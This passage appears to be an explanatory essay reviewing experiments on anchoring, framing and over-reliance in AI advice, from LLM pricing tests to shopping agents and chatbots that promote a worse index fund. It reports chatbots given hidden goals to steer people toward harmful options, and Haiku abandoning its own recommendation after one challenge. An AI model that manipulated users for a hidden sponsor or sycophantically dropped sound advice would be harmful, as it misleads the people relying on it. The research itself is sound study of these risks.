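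Trials inside a working service, like the one by Yan and colleagues, offer some of the advantages of both. Researchers have also registered a trial, *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, with investors from the online community Urvin Finance. The answer is not obvious, because *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found the disposition effect in AI agents that traded in a simulated market.

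The Indian brokerage could have run a better test at almost no cost by choosing at random which clients its advisers rang. Researchers could then have compared everyone on the list with everyone left off it, including the people who did not answer or were not interested:

effect on users = difference in the average outcome between the two groups ÷ difference in the share who used the tool

Suppose the calls persuaded an extra 20 per cent of clients to use the optimiser, and the disposition effect was 0.1 percentage points lower across everyone called. The fall among the clients they persuaded would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or half a percentage point. This calculation assumes that a call affects trading only by getting people to use the tool. The brokerage could check this by having its advisers call a third group about something else.

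## Tests of the advisers' own biases

Asking prices influence the Zillow valuations that buyers use to judge those same prices. A chat assistant's advice can be biased in a similar way within one conversation. A manager who asks what to charge for a product will often mention a price that a colleague has proposed. If the assistant's answer moves towards that price, the manager may mistake it for an independent opinion. An adviser that shares a person's bias can't correct it, so researchers have begun to run bias experiments on the models.

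### What to charge for a T-shirt

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two small language models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt told the model to act as a senior pricing strategist for a brand about to launch a premium T-shirt, and gave the unit cost ($12), a target profit margin and competitors' prices for comparable shirts ($40 to $95). Given no other hint, Haiku recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97.

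The researchers then varied four things:

- the suggested price, from $10 to $1,000
- its source, such as an intern, the user's manager or the consulting firm McKinsey
- the timing, with the suggestion either in the first prompt or in a later message challenging the model's answer
- the amount of detail in the product brief

The table shows how far the average recommendation moved when the suggestion was in the first prompt, and how often the model switched to exactly the suggested price after up to five challenges. Where the two models received different prices, Haiku's comes first.

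| Suggested price | Haiku, average change | Haiku, switched after challenges | GPT-5.4 Mini, average change | GPT-5.4 Mini, switched after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 13% | −$5.26 | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 99.5% | −$8.30 | 4% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 100% | −$4.51 | 69% |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | 100% | +$3.55 | 93% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 100% | +$11.42 | 68% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 99% | +$17.76 | 11% |
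| $160 | +$5.20 | 83% | +$12.74 | 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% | +$5.55 | 0% |

For suggested prices just above and below each model's usual price, these figures give an anchoring index of 0.45 for Haiku and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Those are close to the indexes for the noise listeners in Ariely and colleagues' study (0.49) and for estate agents (0.67). For suggested prices of $10 and $160, the index is 0.04 for Haiku and 0.12 for GPT-5.4 Mini, because both models gave little weight to prices that made no sense for the product.

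Some of this drift is defensible, since a price from McKinsey might reflect real research. Haiku lowered its recommendation by $7.92 when McKinsey suggested $52 and by $2.66 when an intern did. Nobody knows the right price for the shirt, so the experiment can't show that the drift made the advice worse, but it does show that the advice was not independent of the suggested price. Suppose a manager favours $78 and plans to average it with Haiku's recommendation. If Haiku isn't told the manager's figure, it recommends about $64 and the manager settles on $71. If it is told, it recommends about $70 and the manager settles on $74, which counts the $78 twice.

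Haiku adopted a suggested price much more readily when the suggestion came after its answer. The challenge consisted of the question "Are you sure?" followed by the suggested price and its source. A single challenge made Haiku switch in at least 97 per cent of conversations when the suggested price was between $52 and $78, almost regardless of who had suggested it. In one conversation, Haiku first recommended $48, then switched to $160 after being told that an intern preferred that price. It justified the new price by treating the shirt as a luxury product.

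Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a single "Are you sure?" often overturns Haiku's recommendation. But every challenge also contained a price, so the question alone may overturn it much less often. They dropped a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, because its answers were erratic, but it hardly reacted to suggested prices. The two models they kept may therefore make language models as a group look more suggestible than they are.

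A more detailed brief did little to reduce the drift. Removing the target margin and the cost of winning a customer from the brief changed the average drift by less than $2 in either model.

### Agents that do the shopping

An AI agent can also make the purchase itself. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a simulated online shop using ABxLab, software that edits web pages before the agent sees them. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the basket. In some trials ABxLab added a nudge under one product's name, such as a line calling it a best seller or an expert's top pick.

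The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
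| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension. The evidence is strongest for ratings, which 16 of the 17 models reacted to more strongly than people did. The claim is too strong for nudges, because nine of the models reacted to them less than people did when ratings and prices differed. The human figures are also uncertain, since they come from 30 people and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant.

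A strong reaction can also be reasonable. The agents knew nothing about the shopper's tastes, so choosing the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products was a sensible default. Some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", describe a real benefit. The agents also responded much more to whether a difference existed than to its size, which is better evidence of poor judgement. In a follow-up test, even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the price difference only modestly affected how likely agents were to choose the cheaper one.

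Product order is harder to defend as a reason for choosing. When ratings and prices were equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 percentage points less likely to pick the product it saw first. Consistently breaking ties by position may not hurt an individual shopper, but it gives an advantage to whoever controls the order of the listings.

Telling agents what the shopper wanted drastically changed their choices. One sentence about distrusting expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of nudges. But the agents then switched from one simple rule to another, relying heavily on price and ratings.

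### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, from questions about preferences, such as how much risk to accept. In one pair of preference questions, the first offers $1,000 plus a choice between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more. The second offers $2,000 plus a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

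The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. The large models mostly gave rational answers to the ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. On the six questions about preferences, most of these models gave the typical human answer to three to five. Newer and larger models were more rational on beliefs and more human-like on preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the models human preferences, but they did not test this.

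Later experiments only partly fit this pattern. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on risky choices in which the same outcomes were described as gains or losses. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the outcomes were described as losses, a shift in the same direction as in people. The gap usually shrank when the models could read more about the options, but most of the extra information favoured the safe option, so it may have pushed them towards that answer without making them less sensitive to wording.

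Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found the opposite when testing seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on written management decisions. Of six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. Framing reliably moved the models in the opposite direction. Loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, also ran in reverse, though less certainly. The study used only five scenarios per bias, so the choice of scenarios could explain much of the disagreement. The type of model may matter too. Chandramouli and Gernand cite work by Ge and colleagues in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

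An adviser whose preferences are the opposite of a person's does not necessarily correct that person's biases well. A model that takes every favourable gamble may give poor advice to someone who can't afford to lose.

### Anchors and missing knowledge

How much an anchor shifts a model's beliefs depends largely on whether the model already has an answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose notes that this may be reasonable, because the anchor was the only information the model had.

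The T-shirt price falls between these extremes because the brief contained useful facts but no answer to look up. Managers often want help with this kind of question, and ratings are similar. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about earlier scores. Wong's participants let last year's supplier scores influence this year's, and a model given those scores might do the same.

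A model's susceptibility to anchoring seems to depend on its confidence as well as its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but remained susceptible when they had low confidence, even if they were accurate.

Newer models know more facts, which leaves fewer questions on which anchors can sway them. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) used anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of one and a half and described them to the models as random numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their estimates. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests.

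### Prompts that might help

Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment, but the test covered a narrow range, since Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning on average even when it could use 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score in all five scenarios, but the average fell by only 0.015, from 0.163, and the change was not quite statistically significant.

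Bini and colleagues told their models to think like a rational investor, which produced a modest improvement. Adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce bias.

Jhang tried a version of the averaging technique that Aczel and colleagues describe for people. Each model gave five estimates with weights, and software calculated the weighted average. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338, but in gpt-oss-120B it rose from 0.039 to 0.197. A person's second estimate may draw on different memories, whereas a model writes all five estimates in one reply, so each can depend on the one before it.

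The technique also affected a simpler task, in which the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. The answer should be close to 100 per cent. Asking for five estimates raised the error by about 10 points in gpt-oss-120B and lowered it by about 4 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. A company would need to test such a prompt on the model it uses, and again after switching models.

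### The recognition problem

Language models train on textbooks, articles and websites that describe the famous bias experiments and give the right answers. A model that passes a classic test may therefore be repeating a known answer instead of reasoning well.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. They asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the occupation alone. Jev answered the classic version correctly all 500 times, but answered an adapted version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 such problems, it broke the rule in 54 per cent of 15,000 responses.

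Recognising an experiment can also make a model look more biased than it is. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B the same tasks with and without naming the experiment. The gap in safe choices between gain and loss wording was 2 points when the prompt didn't name the framing experiment and 62 points when it did. With the name, the gap was 79 points on invented scenarios that the model could not have memorised. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where other participants all give the same wrong answer, the model never followed them when the experiment was unnamed. When the prompt named it, the model followed them 83 per cent of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. It seems to have reproduced the experiment's famous result.

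This makes it harder to interpret the good advice that the Behavioural Insights Team's assistant, Pip, gave about the hotel and the library. Researchers have written so much about sunk costs that a model may recognise the lesson in a tidy scenario but not in a manager's own project, which will be less tidy.

### Which errors a model might correct

The sunk cost fallacy is still the most promising case. Bose found no meaningful sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, including invented projects. Human studies suggest a gap of about 35 points. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, on both the original and the adapted problem. In the adapted version, however, money already spent raised the probability it gave to investing from 0 to about 9 per cent. That would not matter to someone reading only the final choice, but software that ranked projects by these probabilities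 would favour those that had already cost the most.

Bose's scenarios also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. In a company, the person describing a project's prospects is often the one who wants to continue it. A model can apply the right principle and still recommend continuing because the description it received was too optimistic.

A model can plausibly correct an anchor about a public fact, as Pip did with the number of births. Irrelevant numbers may also have only a small effect on a model's judgements. When Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the result of a dice roll before it chose a prison sentence, a roll of 9 instead of 3 added 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months among the legal professionals in an earlier experiment. The number a manager mentions when pricing a new product is harder to dismiss because it looks relevant.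 The simplest precaution is to ask for a recommendation in a new conversation before mentioning any figure, as Cohen and Hage-Youssef did to measure each model's independent price.

The evidence on framing is too mixed to trust a model without checking it. A user can ask the same question in two separate conversations, once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. If the answers differ, the model is reacting to the wording. Shoppers have less protection against a seller's choice of options, because Pip gave incoherent advice about the decoy subscription and ABxLab's agents reacted strongly to labels on the page.

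A model that starts with sound advice may not keep to it. Haiku abandoned its own price after one message from the user, and a manager attached to a failing project is likely to argue back. These experiments tested sunk costs and pressure from the user separately, so they don't show whether a model that recommends stopping would keep recommending it after the manager replied that the board wanted to continue.

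## Experiments in which the advice was wrong or self-interested

A language model may drift towards a price that its user mentions, and a company can tell it which product to recommend. A bank, for example, could have its chatbot promote the fund that earns the bank the most. Experiments with wrong or self-interested advice can show whether people are using good judgement or copying the advice. Most of the earlier experiments with price checkers and chat assistants could not show this because the advice was good.

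### A choice between two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had 2,300 people set up a savings plan in an invented index fund, which is a fund that follows a market index. Each person received 100 tokens in each of six periods, with 400 tokens worth £1, and chose a fixed amount to invest every period. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index and differed only in their fees:

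- Fund A took 2 tokens from every purchase and 9 per cent of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 tokens from every purchase and 3 per cent of the final value.

final payout = (amount invested each period − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The index grows by the same amount for both funds, so it doesn't affect which one pays more. For someone who invests 50 tokens a period, the part that depends on fees is 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with fund B, so A is better. For someone who invests 100, it is 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. B becomes the better fund above about 66.7 tokens. Participants chose their amount before they saw the exact fees, so for each of them one fund then dominated the other, whatever their appetite for risk.

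Some participants chose without help, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had access to the fees and the person's investment. Its prompt instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund but suggested no arguments. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases, so it could identify the worse fund even when promoting it.

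In another version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that a person playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on the participants' choice. The remaining participants talked to a human, either an ordinary participant or a professional financial adviser. These advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

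| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Ordinary participants who gave advice had a smaller effect in both directions. The effect of financial advisers was in between, but only 200 investors talked to one, and the advisers' success in promoting the worse fund did not differ significantly from the chatbot's.

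The gap of about 53 points between the chatbot's two columns is solid evidence, because the fund it promoted was assigned at random. The comparisons with unaided investors and human advisers are slightly weaker, because the researchers ran those groups on different days. Adjusting for differences between the participants hardly changed these comparisons.

But very little money depended on the choice. On average, the worse fund cost someone who invested 50 tokens a period about 3 pence in total, and someone who invested 100 about 6 pence. People might check a recommendation more carefully if it affected their pension. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors bought needlessly expensive index funds.

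### The people who could choose well alone

Greubel and colleagues also grouped investors by how much they invested. This table shows the percentage who chose the better fund with no advice and with the neutral chatbot.

| | No advice | Chatbot promoted the better fund | Chatbot promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested 66 tokens or fewer (A is better) | 28.1 | 74.4 | 15.8 |
| Invested 67 tokens or more (B is better) | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 |

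The larger investors seemed competent, yet fewer than half chose well after the chatbot argued for the worse fund. At least 39 per cent of this group must have chosen badly when they would have chosen well alone. The researchers conclude that financial literacy may not protect people from biased advice.

The larger investors may have understood less than their score suggests. Without advice, 88 per cent of them chose fund B, but so did 72 per cent of the smaller investors, for whom it was the wrong choice. Most people in both groups probably picked the fund with the lower percentage fee and ignored the fee on each purchase. This happened to be right for the larger investors, but it left them unable to answer a chatbot that pointed to the purchase fee.

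### What the disclosure left out

Telling investors about the bank's interest did not weaken its chatbot. The difference between the two columns was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. But investors learned only that a bonus depended on their choice, not which fund would trigger it, so they could not tell which way to correct. A fairer test would name the fund, so that investors could discount praise for it. In the experiment on political chatbots, readers who learned exactly which position the chatbot would promote did find it less persuasive.

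Greubel and colleagues report a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and an explicit sponsorship notice did not significantly reduce the effect. They also cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which commercial incentives led language models to favour more expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. Human sellers also give self-interested advice. In an earlier study of life insurance in India, agents on commission recommended strictly dominated policies.

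A chatbot can mislead people without special tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed them with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or an assistant with the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

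In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time with either manipulative assistant, so the tactics had no additional effect. With the neutral assistant, they switched 28 per cent of the time according to the results section and 36 per cent according to the abstract. Yet 87 per cent of the people who made financial decisions with the plain manipulative assistant found it helpful. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the index-fund study of what people would do with their own money.

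In the index-fund study, conversations with GPT-5 mini contained no more messages than conversations with human advisers, and most people in both groups sent only one. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate every conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbot's advice averaged 6.2 and the human advice 4.7, and the ratings accounted for most of the chatbot's advantage in one analysis but only about half in another. A model may give higher ratings to its own style of writing, but ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

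### Counting the mistakes that advice causes

The index-fund experiment reveals over-reliance only in groups, because nobody chose a fund before talking to the adviser. To find over-reliance in individuals, a researcher has to record a first answer. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed for this purpose:

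relative self-reliance = correct first answers that people kept ÷ correct first answers that wrong advice contradicted

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected ÷ wrong first answers that correct advice contradicted

Someone with perfectly appropriate reliance scores 1 on both measures. Someone who always copies the advice scores 0 on self-reliance and 1 on AI reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The measures leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

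A high rate of agreement with a program's advice is weak evidence of automation bias. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend, reportedly depart from its assessment in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Without a record of what they would have decided alone, that figure could reflect automation bias or ordinary agreement.

von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with help from an AI. When the AI's training data contained too many cases of dengue fever, people were worse at matching their reliance to its accuracy. Its bias and their own neglect of how rare dengue is also reinforced each other.

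Experts also abandon correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold.

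In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7 per cent, an expert whose own estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed wrong advice to the other side. In 29, an expert who had been on the wrong side followed correct advice to the right one. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. However, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Estimates can move closer to the truth on average and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold more often, and the threshold is what matters to a laboratory deciding whether to run the test.

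The 7 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes estimates that could not have been over-reliance, such as those where the AI was right, so the rate among experts who could have over-relied was higher. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and some experts would have met the criterion for over-reliance after two weeks anyway.

### The same number from an AI and an expert

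A number that people trust as advice can have much the same effect as an ordinary anchor. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested this just before the 2024 Olympic Games. They asked 273 people, many of them involved in the sports, to estimate each team's chance of winning in football, handball and field hockey matches. For most matches, participants also saw a probability from an "AI" or an "expert". The researchers had invented both sources and set the number somewhat above or below a realistic estimate.

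People who saw the higher number gave estimates 4.75 percentage points above those of people who saw the lower one. The two numbers were about 15 points apart, so the anchoring index was roughly 0.32. The index was about 0.36 when the numbers were labeled as coming from AI and 0.27 when they were labeled as coming from an expert, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). Participants were slightly more confident in their estimates with the AI label, by 0.1 on a six-point scale.

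About half of the participants said neither source had helped them, but the numbers still moved their estimates by 2.7 points, an index of about 0.18. They may not have noticed the influence, or may not have wanted to admit it. The influence was probably harmless or even useful, because the researchers' underlying estimates predicted the results better than unaided participants did.

### When following advice is sensible

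Much of the argument for calling AI advice an anchor comes from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Participants used facts such as past failures and absences to predict whether a student would pass a course, usually with a statistical model's prediction beside them. The researchers told them that the model was 85 per cent accurate and picked 15 practice cases to match that figure. In the larger of the two experiments, the model was right on only 60 per cent of the real cases.

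When the model's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the prediction were right only 36 to 38 per cent of the time, unless they also saw the model's confidence level. Rastogi and colleagues call this anchoring bias.

Collins objects that the participants behaved reasonably. They had good evidence that the model was right 85 per cent of the time, and they could have avoided all its errors only by ignoring it. He adds that the advice helped people when it was right, and that the researchers could equally have called this a benefit of anchoring.

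A calculation supports him. Suppose a person is right 62 per cent of the time, as people in this experiment were without help, and that the person and the model make mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the model is right is:

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the model's accuracy and *q* is the person's. With the advertised accuracy of 0.85, the model has a 78 per cent chance of being right when the two disagree, so a person with no other information should accept its answer. With the real accuracy of 0.60, the chance is 48 per cent, so neither answer is much more likely to be right. The participants went wrong because they believed the accuracy the researchers advertised.

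A similar rule applies to estimates on a scale. If a person and an adviser are both right on average and err independently, the most accurate final answer gives the advice this weight:

best weight of advice = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

A person should give the advice a weight of 0.5 if the adviser is equally accurate, 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half the person's, and 0.2 if it is twice the person's. The pathology experts gave the AI a weight of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 appropriate for an equally accurate adviser.

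The weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring. But the countdown also made the experts' own estimates worse, which is a good reason to rely more on the AI. If the AI was as accurate as an expert with plenty of time, the countdown should have raised the best weight from 0.50 to about 0.56, almost the same increase as the experts'.

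People can still rely on advice too much. One sign would be giving it the same weight when the adviser becomes less trustworthy. The index-fund investors followed the bank's chatbot as readily as the neutral one, although they had reason to be more cautious with the bank's. They also had the fees in front of them and could have checked the advice with two multiplications. Their behaviour is therefore closer to automation bias than that of Rastogi's participants, who could not check the advice this way.

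Experiments can also test how well people weigh advice by varying when they see it. The same facts should lead to the same answer in any order, so if people who see the advice before forming a view reach different conclusions from those who see it afterward, at least one group is weighing it badly.

### Judging first

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, simulated a court and varied whether people saw an AI's verdict before or after making their own judgment. They gave 150 people witness statements in three criminal cases and asked whether the probability of guilt was low, medium or high. The invented AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

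Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own. The others gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's and deciding whether to confirm it. The table shows the percentage who were correct in the case where the AI was wrong.

| | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict | 36.8 | 66.2 |
| Verdict with the AI's on screen | 34.2 | 43.2 |

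The 66.2 per cent comes from people who had not yet seen the wrong advice, so the gap in the top row measures the harm the advice did. The bottom row shows whether judging first protects people, and the difference there was not significant (p = 0.256). Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong verdict outright, but another 67 moved to "medium", which was also wrong.

A second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice, 31 per cent got all three right, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the advice first. Order made almost no difference once people had seen both the evidence and the advice. This suggests that participants treated the AI's verdict as evidence and gave it too much weight in cases they could have settled alone.

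Other experiments have found more benefit in having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish so they could suggest a substitute. When the AI was wrong, people who had to decide before seeing its answer were more accurate and less likely to follow it than people who saw its answer immediately, though they still followed it sometimes. In an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate.

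*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often and took no longer. This is an improvement only if they rejected the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

Judging first might also hurt the people who need advice most. Only 28 per cent of the smaller index-fund investors chose well alone, so a rule that made them more attached to their first answer would have made most of them more attached to a mistake. The puzzle-solvers did better by answering before they consulted ChatGPT, but they are only a partial counterexample because they also asked it for help more often.

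### More time, and what a remedy must achieve

Any measure that makes people more sceptical has a cost, because they will also reject some good advice. On yes-or-no questions the trade-off is simple:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a share *p* of the advice is right, and a remedy lowers how often people follow right advice by *r* percentage points and wrong advice by *w* points. The remedy improves accuracy only if *w* ÷ *r* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the advice is right 60 per cent of the time, the remedy must reduce acceptance of wrong advice by more than 1.5 times as many points as acceptance of right advice. The ratio must exceed about 5.7 if the advice is right 85 per cent of the time, and 19 if it is right 95 per cent of the time. A remedy that improves accuracy in experiments with many planted errors may therefore reduce it when the system is usually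 right.

In Rastogi and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 47 people, extra time helped participants reject wrong advice. The researchers reversed eight of the model's correct predictions and gave participants 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 per cent with 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the model about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. The effect of extra time was only just statistically significant, and Collins notes that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

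People can't spend longer on every case, so the second experiment, with 479 participants, was designed to give them more time where it would help most. They had 25 seconds when the model was unsure and 10 when it was confident. Some also saw whether the model's confidence was low or high.

| | Correct overall | Correct when the model was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No model, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
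| Model, about 18 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Model, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with its confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Showing the model's confidence helped people reject its errors when that confidence was low. Those cases made up about a quarter of the total, so a gain of 7.4 points on them should have raised overall accuracy by almost 2 points. It rose by only 0.4, so people lost most of the gain on other cases. They were as accurate as people who never saw the model. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the confidence label, because no group saw the label without the changed timing.

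Professionals also have doubts about such measures. Bach and colleagues watched eye doctors at a Danish hospital use a program that marked retinal images green, yellow or red according to the number of lesions it detected. When all of a patient's images were green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor recalled that the program had marked an image with a large tumour green, because it checked only for signs of diabetic eye disease.

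The researchers then showed six eye doctors a prototype that hid the program's marks until the doctor had made a diagnosis. It asked for a written reason when the doctor found something wrong, and it displayed the program's finding when the doctor had missed something. Three expected better but slower diagnoses. The other three expected no improvement, because they thought their diagnoses were already as accurate as they could be. Nobody measured accuracy, but these predictions suggest that busy professionals may not adopt a remedy that takes longer.

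### Checking the adviser

Regulators could check the advice instead of asking customers to be more suspicious of it. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one would leave the customer at least as well off in every situation, unless the firm records a reason specific to that customer. Software could run this check on the two index funds before the chatbot responded. The check would not catch the more common case in which the promoted product is worse for most people but better for some.

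The EU's AI Act requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI but not whose interests it serves. MiFID II, a set of EU financial rules, forbids incentives for staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product. They also suggest auditing chatbots with unusually low customer satisfaction, but this would be a weak signal, because investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot 4.08 on a five-point scale when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

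### People and AI together

Collins cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 studies. People working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, though teams more often outperformed both on creative tasks. AI help typically improves people's decisions, but they still do worse than the AI would alone, so over-reliance may not be the usual problem.

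Collins argues that people more often depart too far from good advice than follow it too closely. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people could alter an algorithm's forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the algorithm. Those who could change any 10 forecasts made them less accurate.

The index-fund results fit both views. Investors whose chatbot promoted the better fund chose it 87.2 per cent of the time, although following the advice would have given them the better fund every time. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 34.4 per cent of investors chose the better one, compared with 63.7 per cent of those who had no advice. If the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund in a share *s* of conversations, the percentage of investors who chose well would be 87.2 × *s* + 34.4 × (1 − *s*), which exceeds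 63.7 only when *s* is above about 0.55. A chatbot that promoted the better fund half the time would therefore leave the average investor slightly worse off than no chatbot.
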